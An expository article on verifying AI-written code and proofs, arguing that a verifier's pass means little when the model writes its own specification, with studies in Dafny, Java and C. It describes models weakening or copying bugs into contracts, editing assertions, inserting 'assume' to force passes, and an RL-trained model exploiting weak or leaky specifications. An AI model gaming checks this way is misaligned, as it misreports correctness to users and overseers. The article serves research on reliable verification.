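# Keeping the specification that checks AI-written code and proofs independent of the model that wrote them

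## What a verifier's pass says, and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to establish that a program behaves as its *specification* requires. A specification describes precisely, in a form a machine can check, what a program must do or what a theorem says. A *verifier* takes the program and the specification and passes or rejects the program. For decades few people outside research groups used the technique, because proofs took so much labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose correctness proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Language models are changing how much labour this takes. They now write code, proofs about the code and, in many pipelines, the specification too, so it is no longer obvious how much a pass establishes.

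A proof covers every possible input, while testing establishes how a program behaves only on the inputs tried. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a bug affecting one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 random tests (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A proof has no such sampling error, they write, "with respect to the stated formal specification". This qualification matters because the proof does not show that the specification is correct.

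### Contracts, verifiers and proof assistants

The specification for a single function is usually a *contract*, which has two kinds of clause. A *precondition*, written `requires`, limits the inputs on which the function has to work. A *postcondition*, written `ensures`, constrains the result. Dafny is a programming language that has these clauses and a built-in verifier. According to its manual, *Specifications*, Dafny checks the precondition wherever other code calls the function, and the function's body may assume it holds. If a programmer leaves out `requires`, it defaults to `requires true`, which permits every input.

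Dafny turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver can show that no permitted input breaks the contract, the program passes. Frama-C does similar work for C programs. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The specification is the statement of the theorem. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that such a kernel is a few thousand lines long and that users don't have to trust anything else, including the AI. A model's unreliability therefore matters little for the proof itself because, as Kleppmann points out, if the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

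In *Getting Started with Dafny*, Koenig and Leino describe the language's goal as code that is correct "in actually doing what the programmer intended it to do". Dafny can ensure this only as far as someone has written that intention into the contract.

### Sorting a list

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use sorting to show how the two come apart. Suppose somebody wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and writes this contract, in which `a` is the input, `b` the output and `|b|` the length of the output:

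```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, meaning that the number at position `i` is no larger than the number at position `j` whenever `i` comes before `j`. Every correct sorting program meets this requirement.

Now take a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions, so nothing in it can be out of order. The postcondition holds for every input and the verifier passes the program. The verifier has made no mistake. The contract never required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and the repair is to add that:

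```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does. If the empty-list program is given the input [3, 1, 2], the input multiset has three members and the output multiset has none, so the new clause is false. A contract must hold on every permitted input, so this one counterexample is enough, and the verifier rejects the program.

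Adding the clause "every item in the output also occurs in the input" isn't enough, because the empty list satisfies that too. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) describes a similar gap in a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays share. The contract required every element of the result to be in both arrays and allowed no repeats, but it didn't require the result to include *all* the shared elements. Human reviewers had labeled it "strong", their top rating. When Lahiri replaced the correct answer in one test, [4, 5], with [4], the contract still held. Changing one implication sign to "if and only if" closes the gap.

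### The guarantee, stated exactly

Write a specification *S* as a pair, Pre and Post. A program *P* meets *S* when, for every input *x*,

Pre(*x*) implies Post(*x*, *P*(*x*)).

A pass from a sound verifier establishes this for the particular *P* and *S* it was given. (Dafny also checks that the program terminates and never reads outside an array, whatever the contract.) The formula does not include the *intent*, meaning what the person who set the task wanted. That exists in somebody's head or in an English sentence, and no verifier takes it as input.

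Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, calls the two questions *conformance* and *fidelity*. Conformance is whether the program satisfies a formal reading of the requirement, and engines can decide it. Fidelity is whether that reading means what the prose means. No procedure decides fidelity, though a single concrete example can refute it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) points to a problem with measuring success by pass rates. A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is wrong, so a pass on a wrong program is evidence against the specification.

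*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. The researchers reproduced an existing pipeline in which a model (here Claude Opus 4.7) writes Dafny programs for later translation into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of those accepted had no `ensures` clause. For these, Dafny had proved that the programs terminated and stayed within bounds, under some assumed examples, but nothing general about their results. The researchers trace this to the prompt, whose worked example has no `ensures` clause either, and they blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" number, not the pipeline itself.

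### Weak, vacuous, too strong, wrong

A specification accepts some programs and rejects others. MIT's course text *Designing Specifications* (2026) defines one specification as *stronger* than another if the programs it accepts are a strict subset of those the other accepts. Two specifications are incomparable if each accepts a program the other rejects. The programs that satisfy the intent also form a set, at least in principle, and a specification is wrong if the set it accepts differs from that one.

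A *weak* specification accepts some results that the user would reject. A *vacuous* specification is the weakest kind, because every program meets it. A specification is *too strong* if it rejects programs the user would accept, as when it demands the lowest matching index in a search and any matching index would do. A *wrong* specification describes a different task, so it rejects correct programs and accepts incorrect ones. Lahiri also found a wrong specification, written by GPT-4. The task was to remove all elements that have duplicates, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 3, 4], but GPT-4's contract described keeping one copy of each.

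Here is how seven contracts for sorting treat four programs.

| Contract | Correct sort | Always returns empty list | Returns input unchanged | Sorts in decreasing order | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | vacuous |
| `requires false` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | vacuous |
| increasing order | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | weak |
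| same items as input | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | weak |
| increasing order, same items | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | matches the intent |
| strictly increasing order, same items | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | too strong |
| decreasing order, same items | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | wrong |

The strictly increasing contract comes from writing `<` instead of `<=`. No program can meet it, because the input [2, 2] has no strictly increasing arrangement. A contract that is too strict gets noticed because correct programs start to fail, whereas one that is too weak causes no such failures.

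Both vacuous contracts make the implication in the formula above true whatever the code does. `ensures true` makes its conclusion always true. `requires false` makes its premise always false, because the contract applies only to inputs that meet an impossible condition. In Dafny, `requires false` is the more permissive of the two. The program must still terminate and respect array bounds under `ensures true`, but under `requires false` Dafny checks the body assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows, including termination and array safety. Dafny will reject verified code that calls such a function, since no caller can meet the precondition, but this check has no effect if nothing else in the verified program calls the function.

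### When the generator chooses the specification

The *generator* is the model or agent that produces the code. A *generated specification*, or s_gen, is one written by the generator or by another model in the same pipeline. The argument against relying on a verifier's pass when the specification is generated this way has four steps.

1. A pass establishes that the program meets the specification submitted with it, and nothing more.
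2. For every program there is some specification it provably meets. `requires false` always serves.
3. The generator chooses the specification as well as the program.
4. So a pass is available for every program the generator might submit, right or wrong.

So we cannot tell right programs from wrong ones by the pass alone. A person might still have reason to trust the result, such as long experience of this generator writing demanding contracts, but that trust would rest on the experience.

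A contract that repeats the program's mistake is harder to spot than a vacuous one, which is obvious to anyone who looks. Suppose a shop wants 20% tax on the price after discount, but the model's code applies the tax before subtracting the discount. The contract `ensures total == price * 1.2 - discount` looks specific and matches the code, but it contains the same error. Even without bad faith, a single misreading of the request can cause this, because the model carries it into both the code and the contract.

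Shashank's experiments give an idea of how often this happens. In one, three language models each wrote a checkout function from seven rules, two of which conflict. Shipping is free from $50, but adding items must never lower the charge, and with shipping a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. Each model noticed the conflict, resolved it in its own way, and wrote between 134 and 745 tests. Each program passed all of its model's tests but broke a rule. Over ten coding tasks, anyone trusting the models' own tests would have accepted all 33 violations that Shashank counted. He had planted a conflict in each task, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, and the models wrote tests, whereas a verifier would use contracts. But he also tried four hardware designs with formal assertions that a model had written, and those assertions certified 23% of the violated requirements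 as met.

### Bringing in a specification the generator does not control

The remedy is a *reference specification*, s_ref, which the user treats as trusted, fixes before the model answers and keeps out of the model's reach. It may be declarative, stating which results are acceptable without giving a way to compute them, or it may be computable, in which case a model that can read it may be able to copy the answer. De Moura recommends a computable specification in the form of a slow, obviously correct program. The AI then proves that its own fast program is equivalent to the slow one.

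Given s_ref, the direct course is to discard s_gen and verify the code against s_ref. The other course is to keep s_gen and prove that it implies s_ref. MIT's text gives the rule for contracts, which amounts to two conditions, for all inputs *x* and results *y*:

- Pre_ref(*x*) implies Pre_gen(*x*);
- Pre_ref(*x*) and Post_gen(*x*, *y*) together imply Post_ref(*x*, *y*).

If both conditions hold, any code that meets s_gen also meets s_ref. By the condition on preconditions, any input *x* that s_ref permits is also permitted by s_gen. Since the code meets s_gen, its result on *x* satisfies Post_gen. By the condition on postconditions, that result also satisfies Post_ref.

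Vacuous contracts fail this check. The proof would have to show that s_ref accepts every possible result if the contract is `ensures true`, or that s_ref permits no inputs if it is `requires false`. Proving only the converse, that s_ref implies s_gen, does not rule out vacuous contracts, because it is trivially provable when s_gen is `ensures true`. Some evaluations require both directions, an *equivalence proof*, which also catches generated specifications that are too strong. One example is CLEVER, a benchmark that compares generated specifications with hidden reference ones. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports very low success rates on such proofs even for the best models.

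Neither course creates a correct s_ref. Lahiri (2026) states in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

### The objection that generated specifications still catch slips

A specification can still catch errors when the same model wrote the code. If a model specifies "increasing order, same items" and then gets a loop bound wrong, the code will fail verification. The specification restates the code's purpose in a shorter, different form, so a mismatch between the two is worth knowing about. Lahiri cites evidence from Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Postconditions that models wrote from natural-language descriptions caught one in eight of these bugs, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. Amrollahi and colleagues add that a specification is easier to review than a test suite,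 because reviewers may dispute whether it captures the intent but not what it literally states.

The objection is right about slips, since a generated specification catches errors that arise after the model has settled what the task is. It is poor at catching errors in the model's understanding of the task. The Defects4J result also somewhat overstates how well the arrangement works, because the bugs were already in existing projects and the models did not write both the code and the specification. Review can miss weak specifications too. In Lahiri's 2024 study, among the 64 contracts that his tool could analyse, at least three with the reviewers' top label were weaker than the task required.

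Retries are a separate problem, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 30 of them wrong, and a contract for each. For 20% of the wrong programs, the contract is weak enough that the program passes. Assume all 70 correct programs pass too.

With one attempt each, 30 × 0.2 = 6 wrong programs pass. Checking against the generated contracts therefore reduces the share of wrong programs from 30% of all programs to 8% of those that pass (6 of 76).

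If the model can retry after a rejection, up to five attempts in all, and each attempt on those 30 tasks yields another wrong program with a fresh contract, the chance that all five contracts reject is 0.8^5, about 0.33. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore about 0.67. About 20 wrong programs get through, or 22% of the 90 passes. Retrying removes most of the benefit, even though each contract is as strong as before.

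The assumptions are crude, and relaxing them could raise or lower the figure. If half of the retries repaired the program, about 10 wrong ones would still get through. It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. Shashank recalls an old finding that software versions written by separate teams fail together more often than independence would predict, and attempts by a single model are probably even more alike. If every attempt repeated the same contract, the count would stay at 6. But a model that uses the error messages to find and drop the clause blocking it could push the count towards all 30. Reinforcement learning that rewards each verifier pass creates the same pressure during training. If the specification is adequate and stays fixed, no wrong program passes, whether the model gets one attempt or five.

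### Three faults that look the same from outside

A user who sees only "verified" cannot tell which of several things may have gone wrong. The main faults differ in where they lie and what would expose them.

The verifier may be unsound, so that it accepts an invalid proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of 22 July, reports a soundness bug in Lean's kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), published six days later, reports another, from Ramana Kumar. Either bug allowed a malicious program to get a proof of "False" accepted, and every theorem follows from False. Both needed deliberate exploitation, and the developers fixed both. Amrollahi and colleagues call such bugs rare and conclude that an inadequate specification is the only viable point of attack, which now looks optimistic. The defence is a second, independently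 written checker, though Kumar also showed that one proof could exploit Lean's bug together with an unrelated bug in such a checker.

Someone may have altered the specification after it was written. Suppose an agent's sorting program fails verification. If the agent has write access to the contract, it can delete the clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, run Dafny again and report a pass. This can happen even when the verifier is sound and the original specification was fine. Inserting an `assume` statement, which Dafny takes as true without proof, has much the same effect. A reviewer can expose this kind of fault without understanding the specification, by comparing it with a copy kept where the agent cannot reach it.

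The specification may also have been inadequate from the start, as in the sorting example. In that case, a second checker will agree with the first, and comparing files will show no change. Only comparing the specification with what was intended can help, and that requires a person, or at least evidence from outside the proof, such as test cases.

A pass also covers only what was proved, and it depends on other software being correct. In early 2026 AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for inputs under one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a Claude agent attacked this version with more than 105 million randomised runs. The agent found no memory faults in the Lean application code, but it did find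 a crash in the archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorem, and a memory overflow in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on. That runtime belongs to the *trusted base*, everything that must be right for a pass to mean what people take it to mean. The main theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged, but the Lean version passed the library's existing test suite, which ruled this out.

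### Proof-carrying code

The idea of having one party set the specification and another supply the proof goes back to work on operating-system kernels in the 1990s. A kernel can run faster if users can install small programs inside it, but a bad program can corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the *code consumer*, here the kernel, define and publish a safety policy. The *code producer*, whom nobody needs to trust, then delivers the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. In their experiments with network packet filters, the kernel checked each proof once, in one to three milliseconds, and then ran the filter without further checks.

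Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) shows how the scheme prevents the producer from choosing the specification. The consumer's policy contains rules for turning any program into a single logical formula, the *verification condition*, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe. The producer computes this formula to prove it. The consumer recomputes it from the code it received and checks the proof against its own copy, so a producer gains nothing by proving something easier. Tampering with the code or the proof after delivery goes unnoticed only if the program still obeys the consumer's policy and is therefore safe.

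The producer does contribute some specifications, by writing *invariants* into the code. These are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop, and a program with loops needs them. The consumer doesn't have to trust them, because the verification condition requires a proof that each invariant holds and that the invariants imply the consumer's postcondition. A useless invariant only makes the proof fail. This is the same check as the implication from s_gen to s_ref, made three decades earlier.

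Necula writes that the consumer must still trust the proof checker and the soundness of its own policy. The policies in these papers were also modest in scope. One example in the 1996 paper gives a user's program access to a kernel table, where it may read its own entry and write to it only when a tag permits. The postcondition is "true", so a program that did nothing useful would pass. This was appropriate because the kernel's designers wanted to keep their memory intact and had no stake in whether the user's program worked.

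## Models that write the contracts their code is checked against: studies in Java and C

In Necula's proof-carrying code, the consumer set the policy before receiving any program. Most experiments with language models have had no such consumer. The model writes the contract, a verifier checks the code against it, and the experimenters count the passes. Several studies from 2026 examined the contracts in cases that had passed.

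### Java contracts that verified

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models working Java methods and asked for contracts in the Java Modeling Language (JML), whose `requires` and `ensures` clauses work much like Dafny's. OpenJML, a Java verifier, then checked each method against its contract. The study used 782 methods from two existing benchmarks and eleven prompts from three earlier projects, SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench. It also ran two older tools that use no language model.

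Of the 14,936 contracts OpenJML accepted, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. In 1,888 of those cases, the output was the method with no JML at all, which passes trivially. In 840 accepted cases, including some of those without a postcondition, the model had changed the code, so OpenJML had checked a different program.

The share of accepted contracts that lacked a postcondition depended heavily on the prompt. It was about a third for SpecGen and AutoSpec, against 2.6% for FormalBench's prompts. In the most extreme case, an AutoSpec prompt with a Qwen model, OpenJML passed 255 of the 662 methods in the larger benchmark, and all 255 were unannotated. That 38.5% pass rate is slightly above the 37.6% that the study lists as the best result from a language model on that benchmark.

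By the same count, the older tool Houdini beat every model, with 94.2% on the smaller benchmark and 66.9% on the larger. Houdini starts with a large set of candidate clauses and deletes those that the verifier refutes. But the verifier never refutes a precondition, because it assumes preconditions hold when it checks the method, so they accumulate until they contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, so it was in effect `requires false`.

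Misu's team also tried to improve the prompts automatically with GEPA, an optimiser that used GPT-4o to revise the prompt based on the verifier's error messages. A contract scored 1 if it verified, 0.3 if one proof failed, 0.1 if several did and 0 for a syntax error. The weakest prompt, a plain instruction, rose from 39.8% to 46.6% on the smaller benchmark and from 17.8% to 18.6% on the larger. Of the two prompts with worked examples, one did slightly better on the larger benchmark but worse on the smaller, and the optimiser found no improvement to the other prompt. No optimised prompt beat the best handwritten one. The procedure could not have selected for better contracts, because even the trivial contract `ensures true` scores 1.

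### Finding the clause at fault

One method in the study, `changeCase`, swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this contract for it, and OpenJML accepted it:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')
        ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The postcondition is too weak because it would allow 'a' to become 'Q' and puts no limit on the result for an uppercase letter. The precondition is too strong because it excludes characters such as '+' that the method handles correctly.

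FormalBench had already gone beyond pass rates by planting small bugs in the method and counting how many made verification fail. This contract scores 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. These scores rank the contracts correctly but don't show which clause to change. Spec-Harness, the tool that gives the study its name, scores each clause separately. It takes test inputs with their correct outputs and replaces the method body with a stub that fixes one input and one output. OpenJML then has to prove that the clause either accepts or rejects those values, and cases where it can prove neither don't count. For `changeCase`, the answers to the four questions are as follows.

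| Question | Example | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the postcondition accept correct outputs? | 'a' to 'A': yes | postcondition wrong |
| Does it reject altered outputs? | 'a' to 'B': no | postcondition too weak |
| Does the precondition admit valid inputs? | '+': no | precondition too strong |
| Does it exclude inputs on which the method fails? | no such inputs exist | precondition too weak |

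Of the contracts that OpenJML had accepted, 65.2% allowed at least three-quarters of the correct outputs, 40.1% rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones, and only 35.6% did both. The last figure is rough because, when two doctoral students rated 100 of the contracts for adequacy, the tool's assessment matched theirs on 67.

The scores also helped coding agents write better contracts. On tests the agents had not seen, the share of tasks where Codex scored at least three-quarters on both postcondition measures rose with the tool from 60% to 75% on the smaller benchmark, and from 25% to 41% on a sample from the larger one. Claude Code's share rose from 52% to 62% on the smaller benchmark. The remaining gains were too small to rule out chance. But stronger contracts are harder to prove, and Claude Code's pass rate fell from 86% to 74% on one benchmark and from 68% to 45% on the other.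 Judged by pass rate alone, the tool would have seemed harmful.

These gains depended on trusted code. Spec-Harness gets its "correct" outputs by running a reference implementation, so if that implementation had a bug, a contract that matched the buggy behavior would score well.

### When the code may be wrong

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* studies the case where nobody knows whether the code is correct. The researchers collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 wrong. They gave three models the problem statement and one program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a contract in ACSL, the specification language that Frama-C checks.

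One of the problems asks how many cells a diamond of order *n* contains. Order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous shape. The answer is 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, but suppose a program returns 2*n*(*n* + 1) + 1, which gives 5 for *n* = 1. A faithful contract accepts exactly the results that the problem statement allows, so it requires 1 for *n* = 1, and no sound verifier can prove that the program meets it. The same is true of every wrong program, because on some permitted input it returns a result that a faithful contract rejects.

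If the wrong program passes, the contract is either too weak, like `\result >= 1`, or copies the bug, like `\result == 2*n*(n+1)+1`. The study calls a contract that copies the bug "misled".

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong programs that passed (of 903)** | 83 (9.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 69 (7.6%) |
| Contract copied the bug | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Contract too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
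| No branches or loops (of 72) | 29 | 9 | 22 |
| Branches only (of 121) | 34 | 9 | 24 |
| Single-level loops (of 403) | 16 | 15 | 22 |
| Nested loops (of 307) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Correct programs that passed (of 500)** | 73 (14.6%) | 126 (25.2%) | 78 (15.6%) |

For every model, wrong programs passed more often because the contract copied the bug than because it was too weak. The researchers sorted the contracts automatically by running test cases, and their labels agreed only moderately with human ones. But people who labelled a sample of 150 contracts also found more that copied the bug (48) than were too weak (27). This matters for review because a copied bug can look like a detailed and demanding postcondition.

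The counts for nested loops are low because almost nothing verified there, not because the contracts were better. With the same prompt, correct programs with nested loops passed in only 6 of 516 attempts across the three models. Among the simplest programs, where proofs are feasible, 40% of the wrong ones passed with GPT-5.4-mini's contracts.

A pass is evidence of correctness only to the extent that correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. Based on the totals in the table, a correct program was 6.9 times as likely to pass as a wrong one with GPT-5.5, 2.0 times with DeepSeek and 1.6 times with GPT-5.4-mini. If half of all programs are correct, a pass raises the chance that a program is correct to about 87% with GPT-5.5, 67% with DeepSeek and 61% with GPT-5.4-mini. A failure is even weaker evidence that a program is wrong, because about 75% to 85% of the correct programs also failed,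 depending on the model.

The study also tested HoarePrompt, which has the model reason about a program in ordinary English and then judge whether it is correct. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones, a ratio of nearly 14. For all three models, HoarePrompt's verdict was a better guide to whether the code was correct than a formal proof against a contract written by the same model. However, HoarePrompt does not produce a formal proof, and with GPT-5.5 it used over four times as many tokens as the contract method.

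On the correct programs, the models got more passes when they saw only the code (22.7%) than when they also saw the problem statement (18.5%), which helps explain the copying. Given only the code for the diamond problem, GPT-5.5 repeated the code's formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 also had the problem statement, it defined the number of cells recursively, as the statement does, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula matched. The recursive contract was the better check because it would have rejected a wrong formula. A developer who chose the prompt with the higher pass rate would have picked the one that encourages copying.

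### Models that write both

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a requirement in English and a function signature, writes a contract, and then writes code to meet it. The benchmark has 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The researchers grade the contract against a hidden, hand-curated list of obligations. They use an automatic solver to check that the contract's clauses imply each obligation or, for preconditions, that the implication holds in reverse.

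Across four models, 71% of the programs verified, but only about 44% verified against a contract that covered every obligation. The results were worst in C, where 225 of 400 attempts passed, only 67 of them with full coverage.

Kimi-K2.7-Code's results in Rust show that the pass rate is a poor measure of how fully a contract covers the requirement. The model got 91 of 100 programs to verify against its own contracts, but only 57 of those 91 had a contract that covered the whole requirement. It also got 91 to verify against the researchers' curated contracts. When the researchers made the model list the individual constraints before writing its contract, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, and passes fell from 91 to 60.

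Qian's team then let the models use the verifier's messages to repair failed code. They froze the contract during repair so that a model could not make the proof easier by deleting a postcondition or narrowing a precondition. With DeepSeek V3.2 on the C tasks, repair raised the number of passes from 34 to 60, but the number with full coverage rose only from 8 to 11. Freezing the contract prevented the model from weakening it, but could not add obligations the model had left out.

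### Rewriting code and contract together

There is a technical reason to let a model revise both the code and its contract: the two have to fit each other for the proof to go through. Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, give the example of a function that finds the first position of a value in an array. One version moves a pointer along the array and returns from inside the loop. Frama-C timed out on it because no variable recorded how much of the array the loop had already searched. Another version keeps an index and a result variable, which the loop invariants can refer to, and Frama-C proved all 24 of its proof obligations.

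Their pipeline, VeriGen-C, writes code with such variables in it, adds the contract and then repairs failures. It succeeded on 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7% of tasks in three benchmarks, compared with 5.5%, 44.3% and 6.5% when the same model, GPT-5.4, wrote everything in one go. A task counted as a success if Frama-C passed the program and the contract expressed at least part of the requirement. Covering a single branch of the requirement was enough, so these figures don't show how often the contracts were complete.

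VeriGen-C normally repairs the annotations first. It rewrites the code as well only after at least two such attempts, and only if there are signs that the code's structure is blocking the proof. Wang and Sun tested a version without this rule, in which every failure led straight to a rewrite of both the annotations and the code. In that version, 45.0%, 79.3% and 45.3% of the passes had contracts with no functional content, only clauses on matters such as memory safety or the range of the result. The shares with the rule were 9.5%, 0% and 5.6%.

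On FM-Bench, the number of tasks that passed fell only slightly, from 61 to 58 of 70, but the number that also matched the requirement fell from 56 to 9. This is the retry problem from the earlier calculation, since each joint rewrite is another chance to lose the clause that was blocking the proof.

The normal route also lets the model weaken a contract, by softening a postcondition that it judges too strong. As a safeguard, VeriGen-C ends by comparing the contract with the requirement, partly using a language model. An expert who audited 298 of these decisions agreed with 290. The comparison also removed most of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's lead on the benchmark where Wang and Sun tried four models. The model's pass rate of 75.6% was the highest, 17.7 points above GPT-5.4's, but 37.9% of its passes had no functional content, and its lead in successful tasks was only 2.5 points.

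### An edited assertion

A model can also alter a property that somebody else wrote. In the benchmark of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFMBench*, each C program comes with an assertion, and the model adds the annotations that Frama-C needs to prove it. The model returns the whole program, so nothing prevents it from changing the assertion too. One program has an array of fewer than 100,000 elements and an assertion that every element is zero. A model replaced it with this:

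```
//@ assert a[i] == (i >> 16 > 250 ? 1 : 0);
```

The new assertion, which passed, requires element `i` to be 1 if `i` shifted right by 16 bits exceeds 250, and 0 otherwise. Shifting right by 16 bits divides by 65,536 and rounds down, so an index below 100,000 gives 0 or 1. Within this program, the new assertion therefore still requires every element to be zero. Xu and colleagues call the change cheating because they say the array may now contain ones, but the assertion doesn't allow that here. The fault is that the verifier checked a statement the model had substituted for the one in the task, even though the substitution was harmless in this case.

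The researchers checked for such edits by comparing the structure of the returned code with the original and confirming that every original assertion was still there. Across 15 models and the two halves of the benchmark, between 9% and 73% of outputs failed this comparison. Excluding them lowered the measured success rate by about 20%. Many of the edits made no practical difference, such as turning a constant into a macro.

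### The case for generated contracts

The main argument for letting models write contracts is that people rarely write them, so most code would otherwise have none. Qian's team point out that a system answering a request in English cannot assume that a human-written formalisation exists.

A generated contract can also expose a mismatch between the requirement and the code. In the study of contest programs, each model wrote a faithful contract for about a quarter of the wrong programs without being told of any bug, and verification then correctly failed. But many correct programs failed too, so a developer would have to investigate each failure to learn whether the fault lay in the code, the contract or the proof.

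Results are better when the contract is checked against something other than the code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compares generated contracts for 110 Dafny programs with manual solutions and reports only four edge-case faults, one postcondition that was too strong and three preconditions that were too weak. The pipeline also included negative tests, which are assertions that should fail. If one verified, the model had to try again, and this caught weak and missing postconditions in programs that had already passed.

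A contract written for correct code can also protect it against later mistakes. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) tested generated contracts on versions of programs with small planted bugs. Given a contract that the original program met, the verifier could distinguish more than three-quarters of the buggy versions from the correct one. Of the contracts from GPT-5 (Chat), 39.5% both held for the correct program and caught the bugs in the study's tests. This use depends on keeping the contract when the code changes, because a model that regenerates the contract after each edit can copy a new bug into it.

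Vempaty and colleagues built a more careful pipeline, which rejects a component unless at least one of its postconditions refers to a separately written specification, though a model also writes that specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Errors in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures. Developers who now rely on a model's code without checking it might well accept such rates, but they could not treat passing verification as proof that the program does what they asked.

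## Training a model in Dafny against fixed but weak contracts

In most of these studies, the model wrote the contract that its code then had to meet. An obvious remedy is to give the model contracts that it did not write and cannot change. Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a training run that did this with Dafny contracts and used Dafny's verdict on the model's programs as the reward. The reward rose steeply, but some of the contracts required almost nothing of the programs.

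### The training run

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Tan started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each task had an English description, a contract, sometimes a few helper functions, and an empty method body for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265.

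The reward had three levels.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Program builds and verifies, contract unchanged | 1.0 |
| Program builds but does not verify, contract unchanged | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The scoring program checked that the contract was unchanged by comparing the `requires` and `ensures` clauses in the submission with those in the task, ignoring spacing. It also looked for `assume false` and the attribute `{:verify false}`, which can each be used to bypass the proof. A submission that failed either check scored 0 even if Dafny had accepted it, so the model could gain nothing by deleting a postcondition.

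With one attempt per task, the average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539 while the reward on the training tasks reached 0.752, which Tan interprets as overfitting.

These averages include the 0.1 given to programs that only build, so they can be higher than the pass rates. If a share *v* of the held-out programs verified and all the others built, then *v* + 0.1(1 − *v*) = 0.581, which gives *v* = 0.534. If none of the others built, *v* is 0.581. So between 53% and 58% of the held-out programs verified, and partial credit accounts for little of the rise.

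### Two empty passes

Tan then read what the model had written for five held-out tasks, whose outputs he had logged at each checkpoint. The programs that verified were mostly very short, and as training went on the model settled on nearly the same text for each task every time. One of the tasks was a packing problem. In simplified form, with the precondition left out, this answer passed:

```
method Pack(weights: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
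  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The postcondition asks for a number that is not negative, and 0 is such a number. Another task asked for the area of a farm that remains after some land is taken out of it. Simplified in the same way, the helper function, the contract and the answer look like this:

```
function AreaLeft(x: int, y: int): int
{ (x - 1) * (y - 1) }

method Farm(x: int, y: int) returns (result: int)
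  ensures result == AreaLeft(x, y)
{
  result := AreaLeft(x, y);
}
```

Here the contract is demanding, since it allows exactly one result for each input. But it states that result by calling a function that computes it, and the model only had to call the same function. Tan names this *specification leakage*, and he uses *specification hacking* for the general habit of exploiting a weak or leaky specification instead of doing the task. (The CLEVER benchmark tries to prevent leakage by using specifications that cannot be run.)

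The first exploit would hurt users, who would get 0 for every packing problem. The second program is correct as long as the helper function is, so users would have no complaint. But it is useless for training, because the model is rewarded for copying a name and learns nothing about working out the formula.

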